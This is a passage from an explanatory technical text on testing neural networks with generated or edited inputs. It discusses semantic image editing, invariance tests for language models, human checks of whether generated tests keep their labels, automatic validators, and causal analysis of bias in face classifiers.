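The expert arranges them in trees, from general to specific. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, type into truck, bus and sedan, and colour into black, green and blue. Most branches also have an open slot for features that nobody has listed. Testing proceeds in rounds:

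1. Choose a feature near the top of a tree. Ask Qwen-Image-Edit, a model that edits pictures on instruction, to change it and leave everything else alone. With 100 pictures and ten edits of each, this gives 1,000 tests.
2. Run the network and keep the failing pictures, each with its original.
3. Ask a vision-language model what changed in each pair, first with a question about the listed sub-features and then with an open one.
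4. Group answers that mean the same, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and pick the largest groups.
5. Start the next round with these narrower features.

In the driving study, edits to the vehicle in front led first to its colour and type, then to particular colours, including teal, which was not in the tree. The third step looks only at failures, so a change may be common among them just because the editor makes it often. The next round corrects for this by making only that change and measuring how often the network fails.

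Mozumder and colleagues tried SeFaR on the driving requirements, on an experimental NASA rover that has to detect traffic cones and pedestrians, and on Mars pictures in which a network has to find big rocks. The starting pictures for driving and the rover came from generators fine-tuned as in RBT4DNN, so the two tools can work together. These are some of the results:

| Requirement | Edited feature | Tests failed |
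|---|---|---|
| Do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle turned green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle turned blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle turned into a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle turned into a green truck | 25.5% |
| Accelerate at a green light if the road is clear | Whole background | 63.7% |
| | Lighting | 19.2% |
| Do not steer left from the leftmost lane | Whole background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
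| | Traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and pole together | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

On average, 93.4% of the edited pictures met the precondition and 16.3% of the tests failed. The failure rate across all combinations of requirement and feature would be lower, because the researchers left out most of the combinations that produced no failures in the first round.

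In the omitted combinations, edits to the background never broke the requirements to slow down, not to accelerate or not to steer right. Background edits did often break the requirements to accelerate and not to steer left. They could produce all seven results simply by lowering the acceleration output and shifting the steering to the left. The requirements depend only on whether an output is above or below zero, so a tiny shift could fail 90% of the tests. If that is what happened, the requirements that passed are not evidence that the network ignores the background.

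The editing itself could even cause the push, if the editor leaves traces in every picture it redraws. A useful control would be to redraw each picture with the editor without changing any feature. The result for green vehicles is more convincing because it goes in the opposite direction. The network accelerated when it should not have, and background edits never caused that error.

### A pedestrian detector and clothing colour

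Suppose a pedestrian detector must ignore the colour of people's clothes. With RBT4DNN, the tester could write "if a pedestrian in a black coat is in front of the car, the network shall report a pedestrian", and the same for yellow coats. A vision-language model finds the black and yellow coats in the training pictures, and the tester fine-tunes one generator for each colour. Say the detector reports no pedestrian in 90 of 1,000 pictures generated for black coats and 30 of 1,000 for yellow. The colour may be responsible, but so may the lighting. RBT4DNN's pictures closely follow the training pictures in their other features, so if people in the training data wear black mostly at night, the generated people will too. The tester could add "in daylight" to both preconditions, but only after thinking of lighting as a possible cause. Some generated pictures may also contain no pedestrian, or the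 training data may have too few yellow coats to learn from.

With SeFaR, the tester starts from 100 pictures in which the detector finds the pedestrian, and has the editor recolour the clothes. If many of the failures involve grey coats, the next round makes only grey ones. Each failure now comes with a picture of the same person on the same street, which is much better evidence about colour. The vision-language model might also report that the editor added a hood in many failing pictures, and the tester could then try hoods separately. (The rover study included a pedestrian requirement, but it edited only the background.)

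The editor may change more than the coat. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) found that an editor from the same family as SeFaR's tended to change regions unrelated to the instruction, in one case a woman's appearance. If the editor also makes the pedestrian smaller, the detector may fail because of the pedestrian's size. The image would still pass SeFaR's precondition check, because there is still a pedestrian in front of the car.

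*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a more direct check. One model outlines the region that should change, here the coat, and a program corrects for small shifts of the whole picture, then measures where the pixels changed. This would catch a new face or a different street, but not reflective strips added to the coat. Another option is an editor like *HorizonWeaver* (2026), whose training on driving scenes penalises changes outside a marked area.

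### When words work better than latent directions

Naming the feature in words works better when the tester already has a requirement. The test then has a stated meaning that other people can read, and diffusion models can generate a whole street scene, which a StyleGAN trained on faces cannot. Latent directions make it easier to change a feature gradually and find the point at which the network's prediction changes. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that text alone cannot reliably turn numbers into gradual visual changes, and that text-driven edits often altered unrelated features.

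The larger difference is in what each can discover. Detect found that a glasses classifier reacted to eyebrow height, although nobody had listed eyebrows as a feature to test. SeFaR's open slots narrow this gap, as teal and the traffic light poles show. But a tester still has to choose the tree, and one who lists only features of the vehicle in front will learn nothing about the background. SeFaR can also find a new feature only if the editor happens to change it and the vision-language model can describe it.

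A tester can search a latent space without naming the feature first, but then has to interpret the result, which Dunn and colleagues often couldn't do. Both approaches require checks for side effects. A tester can measure a latent direction's leakage on a sample of seeds and then reuse the direction, but a text-guided editor may carry out the same instruction differently on each picture, so the tester has to inspect every failing pair. It would make sense to combine the two, using a latent search to find suspicious features and text-guided edits to test them in realistic scenes.

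### Invariance tests for text models

Changing a named feature is easier in text, since the tester can replace a word. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that includes invariance tests for text. For instance, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should not change the tweet's sentiment. Switching locations changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment model in 20.8% of cases, Amazon's in 14.8% and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Those models date from 2019 and 2020. Most of the edits to the text came from templates and word lists that people had written.

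More recent methods often have a language model write the variants. The text is more natural, but its meaning may shift. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives replacing a word with its synonym as an example of a change that should preserve sentiment, but Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) point out in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that "superb" is stronger than "great". Their study, the source of the 560,000 tests mentioned earlier, collected 191 relations between inputs and outputs from 44 papers and implemented 36 of them. False alarms most often came from variants that had changed too much or too little. In one, a simulated typo turned "capital" into "apitpul".

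Rerunning a test doesn't filter out such variants, because a bad variant stays bad in every run, while a language model's mistakes vary between runs. When Cho and colleagues repeated the failed tests until each had run ten times, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad variants appeared every time, compared with 21% of the real faults.

Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, filter the variants before counting failures. They hide each word in turn to find the one that most affects the prediction, then have a language model weaken that word or add a distracting one. A second model estimates whether the original and the variant imply each other, and a third checks that the variant is still fluent.

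The filter changes which method looks best. On film reviews, deleting the most influential word changed the answer of DistilBERT, a small language model, in 17.57% of cases before filtering and 1.71% after. Having a language model weaken the word instead changed the answer in 7.10% of cases before filtering and 2.54% after.

People judged that 94.7% of the variants that passed the meaning check kept their label. The other 5.3% is more than the 2.54% of variants that caused failures, so variants whose label changed could in principle explain many of the failures. The thresholds are also loose enough to pass one of the paper's examples, which changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". A sentiment model would arguably be right to change its answer there.

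With longer answers, it is also hard to decide whether two of them are the same. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) rephrased 19 reasoning problems, reordered their facts and changed their length or setting. They counted an answer as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05. The most stable of the seven models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave stable answers 79.6% of the time. They conclude that larger models are not more robust, but the larger Hermes model was stable more often than the smaller one (67.1% against 50.7%). The measure also compares wording, so a model that explains the same correct answer differently can count as unstable.

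In medicine, researchers can compare how much a model's answers vary with how much experts' answers do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the patient's gender and the style and format of clinical texts, then asked clinicians and language models whether the patient could manage at home, should see a doctor or needed more resources. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes to gender and style altered the models' recommendations more than the clinicians'.

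## Checking that generated inputs are realistic and keep their label

If a search turns a 5 into a 6, the correct answer "6" looks like a failure. The same can happen with text when a rewording changes a sentence's meaning.

### Realism, validity and labels

A tester can check whether a generated picture looks real, whether a person can label it, and whether it keeps the seed's label. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels. They point out that a digitally altered picture of a dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. A photograph of a car looks real but is not a valid input for a network that classifies animals.

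Here are some pictures that a generator might produce from a handwritten 5:

| Picture | Looks real | Valid | Keeps the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear 5 with oddly broken strokes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A neat 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A grey smear | No | No | No |

Ordinary programs can often reject bad inputs. For example, a square-root function can raise an error when given a negative number. But a neural network accepts any picture of the right size, so the animal classifier will label even the car as an animal.

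### Why a search collects changed labels

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures from correctly labelled seeds, and 50 of them show a different class from their seed. If the network under test is wrong on 2% of clear pictures, it misclassifies about 19 of the 950 pictures that kept their label and classifies about 49 of the other 50 correctly. The tester compares every answer with the seed's label and so counts about 68 failures, but the network was right in about 49 of them (72%).

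If c is the share of pictures whose label changed and e is the network's error rate, the share of apparent failures that are false is roughly

c / (c + (1 − c) · e).

The false share rises as the network improves. It reaches 91% if the error rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, and 100% if the network is perfect. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier study in which they found a similar pattern for validity. Failures generated for a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one.

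The calculation assumes that the pictures are a random sample, but a search favours the ones that change the network's answer. Maryam and colleagues, for example, minimise

fitness(x) = (confidence in the seed's class) − (highest confidence in any other class).

When the seed is a 5, a good classifier gives a real 6 a very low score on this measure. Turning the 5 into a 6 therefore meets the search objective very well, and is often easier than finding a 5 that the network misclassifies. The generator can also draw a 6 well.

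False failures do further damage if the tester retrains the network on them with the seeds' labels, because the network then learns to classify some 6s as 5s. A changed label can also hide a fault, because the tester records a pass when the picture has become a 6 and the network still outputs "5".

### What people saw in the pictures

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens by running five test generators on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and ImageNet photographs. SINVAD changes latent codes, and the tool by Dunn and colleagues changes a generator's activations. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, while DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points.

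For each digit dataset, each tool produced 100 failures from images of 5s. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 failures from images of pizzas. Two people looked at each picture, and 220 people took part in total. For digits, they chose one of the ten digits or an option for pictures that showed no digit. For pizzas, they chose "pizza", the network's answer, another object, or no real object. The researchers dropped pictures when the two people disagreed about validity.

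In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of the remaining pictures that people considered valid. The second is the percentage of valid pictures that kept the seed's label.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Dunn and colleagues | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
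| DeepJanus | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | – |

SINVAD's house numbers show that validity is a poor guide to whether an input keeps its label. Two assessors disagreed about 26 of the 100 pictures, rejected 7 and accepted 67 as house numbers, which is about 90% of the pictures they agreed on. Only about six of those 67 (9%) were still 5s. If all 100 pictures had been reported as failures, about 94% of the reports would have been wrong or doubtful.

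Even unaltered house numbers are hard to read, because the pictures are tiny and often include parts of neighbouring digits. DLFuzz adds only slight noise, yet half of its valid house numbers apparently changed label too. Slight noise should rarely turn a 5 into another digit, so people probably misread some of these pictures. The 46% for Dunn and colleagues' tool may therefore be close to what people would manage on lightly altered pictures, although DeepXplore's 79% is evidence against this. Having the same people label unaltered house numbers would have settled the question. SINVAD's 9% is too low for blurry pictures alone to explain.

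Dunn and colleagues' tool scored 20 out of 20 on pizzas, above the roughly 80% in their 2020 study. But that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, and pizza is only one class. SINVAD's 83% on pizzas is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only six pictures.

### Automatic validators

Riccio and Tonella also tried DAIV and SelfOracle, two programs meant to reject invalid pictures without human help. Both contain a variational autoencoder trained on the same pictures as the network under test. An autoencoder usually rebuilds familiar kinds of picture well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a bad reconstruction suggests the picture does not belong to the task.

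SelfOracle, originally a monitor for self-driving cars, measures the reconstruction error. It fits a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the errors on the training pictures. The tester chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α, and the threshold θ follows from

P(error > θ) = α.

Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so that the program would wrongly reject about one training picture in 10,000.

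DAIV, short for distribution-aware input validation, predicts a mean and a spread for every pixel. A picture gets a high fidelity score if the means are close to its pixels and the spreads are small. The tester supplies pictures that do not belong to the task, and DAIV chooses the score threshold that best separates them from pictures that do. As the outside pictures, Riccio and Tonella used clothes for handwritten digits, animals and vehicles for house numbers, and celebrity faces for ImageNet.

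The programs accepted 84% of the generated pictures, and their results matched people's judgments 78% of the time on average. Riccio and Tonella call this a good match, but a program that accepted every picture would have matched about 88% of the time, averaged the same way, because people also accepted most of the pictures.

The result is worse for latent-space tests. People rejected 26 pictures made by SINVAD and Dunn and colleagues' tool, but neither validator rejected any of them. DAIV rejected 11 other pictures from these tools that people considered valid.

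Four of the 26 were ImageNet pictures from SINVAD that people saw as incoherent patches of unrelated things. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns many edges, textures and colours, which let it rebuild almost any picture, even a meaningless one. It also rebuilt the celebrity faces well, so the fidelity scores of the two collections overlapped and no DAIV threshold could separate them well.

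On simple pictures, the validators make the opposite mistake and reject images that people can read. All MNIST digits have a black background, so faint background noise is unlike the autoencoder's training data, though it hardly bothers a person. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read. Both validators rejected all 46 readable house numbers from DeepJanus because they were black and white.

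The validators measure whether a picture consists of patterns from the training data. A generator trained on the same data is designed to produce such patterns, so its pictures will nearly always pass. The validators also don't use the seed's label, so a clear 1 made from a 5 can pass because it is easy to reconstruct.

Riccio and Tonella suggest adding slight noise to the validators' training pictures and including information from people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) follows the second idea, combining several measures of how much a picture has changed with active learning, in which a program selects examples for people to label and learns from their answers. Using several measures instead of one improved average accuracy by at least 5.4% over earlier methods, and active learning added another 7.5%. This seems a better direction than relying on reconstruction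 alone, but the method only separates valid pictures from invalid ones, so somebody also has to check the label.

Another automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), has a narrower use. It measures how far the features of a set of generated pictures are from those of real ones. When Weissl and colleagues varied the learning rate of HyNeA, their diffusion-based tool, FID and people's realism ratings ranked the settings similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82. FID can therefore help a tester tune a generator. The tester cannot use it to decide which pictures to discard, because it describes the whole set.

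The drift that Duan and colleagues measure does apply to single tests. They calculate it as

d = 1 − (φ(seed) · φ(test)) / (‖φ(seed)‖ ‖φ(test)‖),

where φ is DINOv2's list of features for a picture. On ImageNet, Latte's average was well below Mimicry's, but the gap was only about as large as the standard deviation of Latte's own distances. If they roughly follow a bell curve, about 15% of Latte's tests moved further from their seeds than Mimicry's average test. Duan and colleagues did not ask people to check the labels, so nobody knows at what distance labels start to change. A tester could find out by having people label a few hundred pairs at different distances.

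### From apparent failures to real ones

Maryam and colleagues skipped automatic validators and asked 364 people to label the failures from their comparison of generators. The table shows the results for the larger of their two perturbation steps. Each cell gives the number of pictures the network misclassified, how many of those both assessors considered valid, and how many of the valid ones also kept the seed's label.

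| Pictures | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

When a GAN generated handwritten digits, the network misclassified 96 of the pictures. Both assessors saw a digit in 67 of them, and 42 of those still showed the seed's digit, so 44% of the apparent failures were real. When a diffusion model generated house numbers, there were 95 apparent failures. Only 22 of these pictures were valid, and only four kept the original label, so 4% of the failures were real. Across the whole table, 363 of 1,104 apparent failures were real, about a third.

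The drop from the first number to the second includes pictures on which the assessors disagreed, so not all of the excluded pictures were clearly invalid. Even so, a tester who counted only apparent failures would choose the wrong generator. On house numbers, diffusion produced the most apparent failures but the fewest real ones. On handwritten digits, the autoencoder produced slightly more apparent failures than the GAN but fewer real ones.

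The share of images that kept their label also differed between ImageNet classes. Diffusion kept the label of 86% of the valid pizzas but only 56% of the valid teddy bears. One guess is that a slice of pizza can change shape a great deal and still be pizza, whereas a teddy bear may fairly easily turn into some other toy. A tester should not assume that a rate measured on one class holds for another.

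The search method, as well as the generator, affects whether inputs keep their label. Maryam and colleagues and Dunn and colleagues both used BigGAN to generate pictures of pizzas. Maryam and colleagues added random noise to BigGAN's input numbers, and 51% of the valid pictures kept their label. Dunn and colleagues' tool follows the gradient instead, and all 20 of its pictures kept their label in Riccio and Tonella's study. The gap is large, although the two studies tested different classifiers and gave people different answer options.

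With steps a tenth as large, 38% of apparent failures were real (271 of 715), compared with 33% for the larger steps. Smaller steps helped most with diffusion on house numbers, where they left 15 real failures instead of four. Elsewhere the larger steps often gave more usable tests, and Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or labels. However, their search doubles its step after every round without progress, so some of the "small-step" tests may have involved large steps.

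Newer tools can do better on photographs. Weissl and colleagues had people rate ImageNet tests from HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench (Maryam and colleagues' framework). The raters scored each picture's realism and said whether it showed the seed's class or they were unsure.

| Tool | Kept the seed's class | Realism, from 0 to 1 | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
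| GIFTbench | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is too large to be due to chance. The GIFTbench figures come from only four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears, so they are a rough guide at best. Twenty raters took part, with nine or 11 rating each picture. Their agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. Kappa is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For example, if two raters would agree 60% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.34 would mean they agreed about 74% of the time.

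Asking a yes-or-no question may also have raised the scores. Someone asked "Is there a hen in this picture?" may say yes to a bird they would have called a cock if they had chosen from a list. Even at 79%, about one in five apparent failures may not be real failures.

### Keeping latent codes in the usual range

Testers can also try to prevent bad pictures by restricting the latent codes. Clamping replaces any number outside a chosen range with the nearest limit:

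clamp(z) = min(max(z, low), high).

Dunn and colleagues' tool keeps activations between the smallest and largest values observed during the generator's training, while SINVAD does not restrict its codes. Riccio and Tonella think this probably explains why SINVAD produced incoherent ImageNet pictures and house numbers that no longer matched their labels. This is plausible for ImageNet, where both tools used BigGAN. On house numbers, though, Dunn and colleagues' generator also received the intended label, which alone could account for the difference. On handwritten digits, SINVAD preserved slightly more labels without limits than Dunn and colleagues' tool did with them.

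Maryam and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that clamping is essential for generating valid pictures. It is not sufficient, since they used it in the search that left four real failures out of 95.

One reason is that clamping treats each number separately. If a generator has 100 latent numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, a sample of 1,000 codes contains 100,000 numbers, which will range from about −4.4 to 4.4. Clamping to that range would not change a code in which every number is 3. But that code is at a distance of 30 from the centre, while typical codes are at about √100 = 10, so it is far from anything the generator was trained on. A limit on total distance, like the one CIT4DNN uses for coverage, would exclude it. Neither kind of limit ensures that an input keeps its label, because a digit that has turned into an ordinary 6 can also be within range.

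Truncation, which StyleGAN controls with the setting ψ, instead moves the whole code towards the average. If the average value of one coordinate is 0.2 and a seed has 1.2, ψ = 0.6 changes the seed's value to 0.8. Clamping would leave 1.2 unchanged, since it affects only extreme values. Applying the same ψ to all codes also shrinks the distance between any two of them by the factor ψ, so the pictures become less varied.

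In their 2026 study of truncation, Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 tests per setting that changed the network's answer, then asked two people whether each was a valid example of the source class. A test judged valid had therefore also kept its label. On MNIST, the number of accepted tests rose from 11 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6. A rise this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but the result is less convincing because it was the best of five truncation levels. On Fashion-MNIST, people accepted at least 23 of 25 tests at every level, so there was little for truncation to improve.

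The study also reports that the "fault rate", the number of accepted tests divided by the number of seeds tried, doubled with truncation, from 2.18% (11/504) to 4.39% (20/455). Most of this increase comes from the same improvement in validity, and it does not show that truncation uncovers more weaknesses in the network. The search needed almost as many seeds to find 25 changed answers with truncation (455) as without it (504).

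Much of the benefit may come from better seed pictures. Merabishvili and colleagues required each test to look very similar to its seed picture, so a person who rejected the test would often have rejected the seed picture too. In one of their examples, a malformed digit became readable and the network's answer changed, both at ψ = 0.55.

The researchers also tried an adaptive version that truncates each seed only as far as necessary. It needed only 161 seeds to find 25 tests, and the average visual difference between accepted tests was 0.252, compared with 0.194 without truncation. The researchers recommend this version as requiring the least human effort, but they measure effort in seeds per accepted test, even though people judge only the tests. People accepted 15 of the 25 tests, so each accepted test required 1.67 judgements on average, compared with 1.25 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. The adaptive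 version therefore makes sense when generating images is the bottleneck, and the fixed setting makes sense when labelling is.

### Does a test have to look real?

Dunn and colleagues argue that an unrealistic picture can still show that a network uses the wrong features, as long as people can recognise the class. For example, if a network recognises an unrealistic palace but answers "castle" when clouds appear, something is wrong with how it distinguishes palaces from castles. Weissl and colleagues disagree, saying that a stylised or cartoon-like picture is arguably not a valid test even if the object is identifiable.

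This is partly a dispute about what "valid" means, because Riccio and Tonella's definition counts a recognisable cartoon as valid. Otherwise, the answer depends on what the tester wants to find out.

Dunn and colleagues are right if the aim is to show that a network depends on the sky at all. The network labelled the unrealistic palace correctly before the generator added the clouds, so the original image serves as a control. This argument requires the rest of the picture to stay the same. If the generator also blurs the towers when it adds the clouds, the blur may have changed the network's answer. It is therefore more useful here to compare how realistic the seed and the test look than to ask whether either would pass for a photograph.

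Realism matters much more for estimating how often the network will fail in use. A network that fails on 30% of strange-looking generated palaces may fail at a very different rate on photographs of real ones, even if every label is correct. The same goes for comparing two networks, because one may just cope better with the generator's artefacts. Weissl and colleagues report that on driving scenes, GIFTbench mostly degraded the pictures until the object detector stopped working reliably. An engineer could learn from this that the detector needs clean pictures, but not which features of a road scene confuse it.

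Dunn and colleagues also argue that a network meant to see as people do should handle unrealistic pictures that people recognise. This is reasonable for a photo search engine, whose users may well upload drawings, but there seems to be little reason to require it of a factory's camera system.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure needs only a few hundred human judgements for each type of test.

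1. Have people label the seeds, and discard any that do not clearly show the intended class. Keep some of the good ones, unaltered, for step 3.
2. Run the network on the tests and keep the passes as well as the failures.
3. Mix random samples of the failures, the passes and the unaltered seeds. Give them to at least two people who know neither the seed's label nor the network's answer.
4. Ask which label fits, with "none of these" and "unsure" among the options. If there are too many classes to list, offer the seed's class, the network's answer, some similar classes and "something else".
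5. Count the failures that kept their label, changed it, became invalid or divided the assessors, and report all four numbers.
6. If the result is supposed to say something about normal use, collect realism ratings too, for the seeds as well as the tests.
7. Use an automatic validator only if it agrees with people on pictures from the same generator, including the ones they rejected.

Suppose a network fails 400 tests and assessors check the inputs from 100 of them. They find that 60 kept their label, 22 changed it and 10 were invalid, and they disagree about the other 8. About 60% of the failures are then real, give or take 10 percentage points, which is 200 to 280 of the 400. If the assessors also gave the wrong label to one in ten of the unaltered seeds, some of the 22 changed labels are probably their mistakes.

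The tester should check the sampled passes just as carefully. If people say that a picture now shows a 6 and the network still answers "5", the tester should count it as a failure, but as an ordinary misclassification rather than a broken invariance.

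## Deciding what a failure or a pass shows

If people confirm that a changed picture kept its label, the network is wrong to give it a different one. But the feature the tester meant to change may not have caused the mistake, because other features may have changed with it.

### Whether the changed feature caused the failure

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, ran into this problem with a classifier that detects smiles. They wanted to know whether features such as makeup, age or a beard affected its answers. For each feature, they took the latent codes of 800 celebrity photographs that had it and 800 that did not, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups. Moving a code in the direction d, at right angles to the boundary, adds the feature. The classifier's sensitivity to d is the average change in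 its score,

S = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))],

where G is the generator and f the classifier. Both groups had the same share of smiling faces, so that d would not add or remove a smile.

Moving along the makeup direction changed the classifier's answer on some faces even though the mouths looked the same. But it often also changed the hair, and sometimes added or removed a beard. As Denton and colleagues point out, a large S can mean that the classifier reacts to the intended feature or to something else that d changes. Here the classifier has a fault either way, as long as the mouths really stayed the same. The researchers judged this by looking at examples, and left ratings by a larger group of people to future work.

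A classifier can have a small S even if it responds to the feature. If changing the feature turns 10% of the answers from "smiling" to "not smiling" and another 10% the other way, the average change is zero. The researchers therefore also counted the changes in each direction separately.

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) collected the human ratings that the smile study lacked. They tested classifiers that predict whether people would see a face as male or female. An earlier study of photographs of members of parliament found that commercial classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women. In those photographs, almost no light-skinned women have short hair. A classifier that relies on hair length could therefore do worse on dark-skinned women even if skin colour itself had no effect.

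To separate the two features, the researchers generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, had people rate them, and fitted a linear formula that predicts each feature from the latent code w:

scoreⱼ = nⱼ · w + bⱼ.

Moving along nⱼ changes feature j, but it also changes feature k unless nⱼ and nₖ are at right angles. The correction subtracts the overlap. With two features and directions of length 1, it is

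v_hair = n_hair − (n_hair · n_gender) n_gender.

Suppose the overlap n_hair · n_gender is 0.5. A step of length 1 along n_hair then raises the hair score by 1 and the gender score by 0.5. Adding the corrected direction v_hair to the code raises the hair score by 0.75 and leaves the gender score unchanged, so raising the hair score by 1 requires adding 1.33 times v_hair. Since v_hair has length 0.87, this moves the code about 1.15 times as far as the step along n_hair. In the examples, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine before the correction, but not after it.

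The researchers then made 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each feature of each face, and their ratings replaced the intended values. If the generator was supposed to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man. After the researchers removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, 5,713 of the 8,000 remained. The whole study used 520,000 ratings, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each and took about ten hours to collect.

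### Adjusting for leakage that remains

The correction did not remove all the leakage. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard too, which can hide an effect completely. In this invented example, the classifier makes twice as many errors on long-haired men as on short-haired men with the same amount of facial hair:

| | Errors without a beard | Errors with a beard | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
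| Short hair | 80 of 800 (10%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Long hair | 40 of 200 (20%) | 32 of 800 (4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that long hair helps the classifier. Comparing men with beards to other men with beards avoids this mistake. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this for all the rated features at once with a logistic regression,

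ln[P(error) / (1 − P(error))] = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxⱼ,

where xⱼ is 1 if the face has property j and 0 otherwise. The coefficient βⱼ estimates the effect of that property when the others stay the same. It leaves out any effect that works through another property in the formula. For example, the coefficient for gender excludes errors that occur because women wear more makeup.

They tested two classifiers they had trained themselves. On the photographs of parliamentarians, both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. On the matched faces, hair length, makeup, facial hair, age and gender affected the error rate, while skin colour had a negligible effect. A developer who saw only the results on the photographs might add more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the results on the matched faces are a reason to add long-haired men, short-haired women and children of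 all skin colours.

The finding about hair is more secure than the finding about skin colour. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. If the classifiers associate earrings with women, the earrings made dark-skinned women easier to classify and may have hidden a real effect of skin colour. The results also don't show that the commercial classifiers are unaffected by skin colour, because the researchers did not test them on the matched faces.

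If dark-skinned women in some population tend to have shorter hair, a classifier that relies on hair length will make more errors on them. Ordinary photographs are the right evidence for measuring that harm, even though matched faces are better for finding its cause.

A matched set that covers every combination of seven two-valued features needs 128 pictures per seed. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) proposes fractional designs, which use a chosen subset of the combinations. Eight pictures are enough to estimate seven separate effects, but only if pairs of features have no important joint effects, because joint effects would be mixed into the estimates of the separate ones.

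Testing many features also produces false alarms by chance. At a significance level of 1%, 250 comparisons would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms if no feature had any effect. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) corrected for 250 comparisons and still found that several facial features affected particular detectors of generated faces.

### Grouping failures

A search that targets no particular feature may return thousands of failures. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) grouped such failures by latent code in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks Using Gradient-Based Search*. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder on 43 classes of German traffic signs. Its decoder receives the class separately from the 16 latent coordinates, so the coordinates can represent properties that vary within every class, such as brightness and size.

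For each test, the search picks a class c and a random code z, with every coordinate between −1 and 1. It then repeats the following step 20 times:

δ ← clamp(δ + 0.05 · sign(∇L), −0.5, 0.5).

L is the network's error on the decoded picture, so each step moves the code z + δ in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely. No coordinate can move more than 0.5 from its starting value.

The search produced 86,000 tests in about seven minutes, and the network misclassified 76% of them. With random codes and no search, it misclassified about 8%. A more accurate network misclassified 44% with the search and 1.7% without it. The search is efficient, but 76% is not an estimate of how often the network fails on the road. Each test's label is the class given to the decoder, so some failures may be on road signs that people couldn't read either.

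Speth and colleagues then ran a clustering algorithm on the codes of the failures. It finds regions where many codes lie close together and leaves out isolated codes. Decoding the centre of a cluster gives a typical picture for a person to inspect.

To check whether the clusters correspond to real faults, they trained a network with a deliberate fault. They gave wrong labels to training pictures with bright borders, about 10% of the total, and test accuracy fell from 89.1% to 80.8%. They then averaged the latent codes of random pictures with bright borders to get a reference point for the fault. For "no passing" signs, the faulty network had a cluster of 385 failures whose centre differed from the reference by at most 0.41 on any coordinate. The clusters from the original network were all more than 1.09 away. The centre of the faulty network's cluster decoded into a sign with a bright border,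 which a tester who didn't know about the fault could have noticed.

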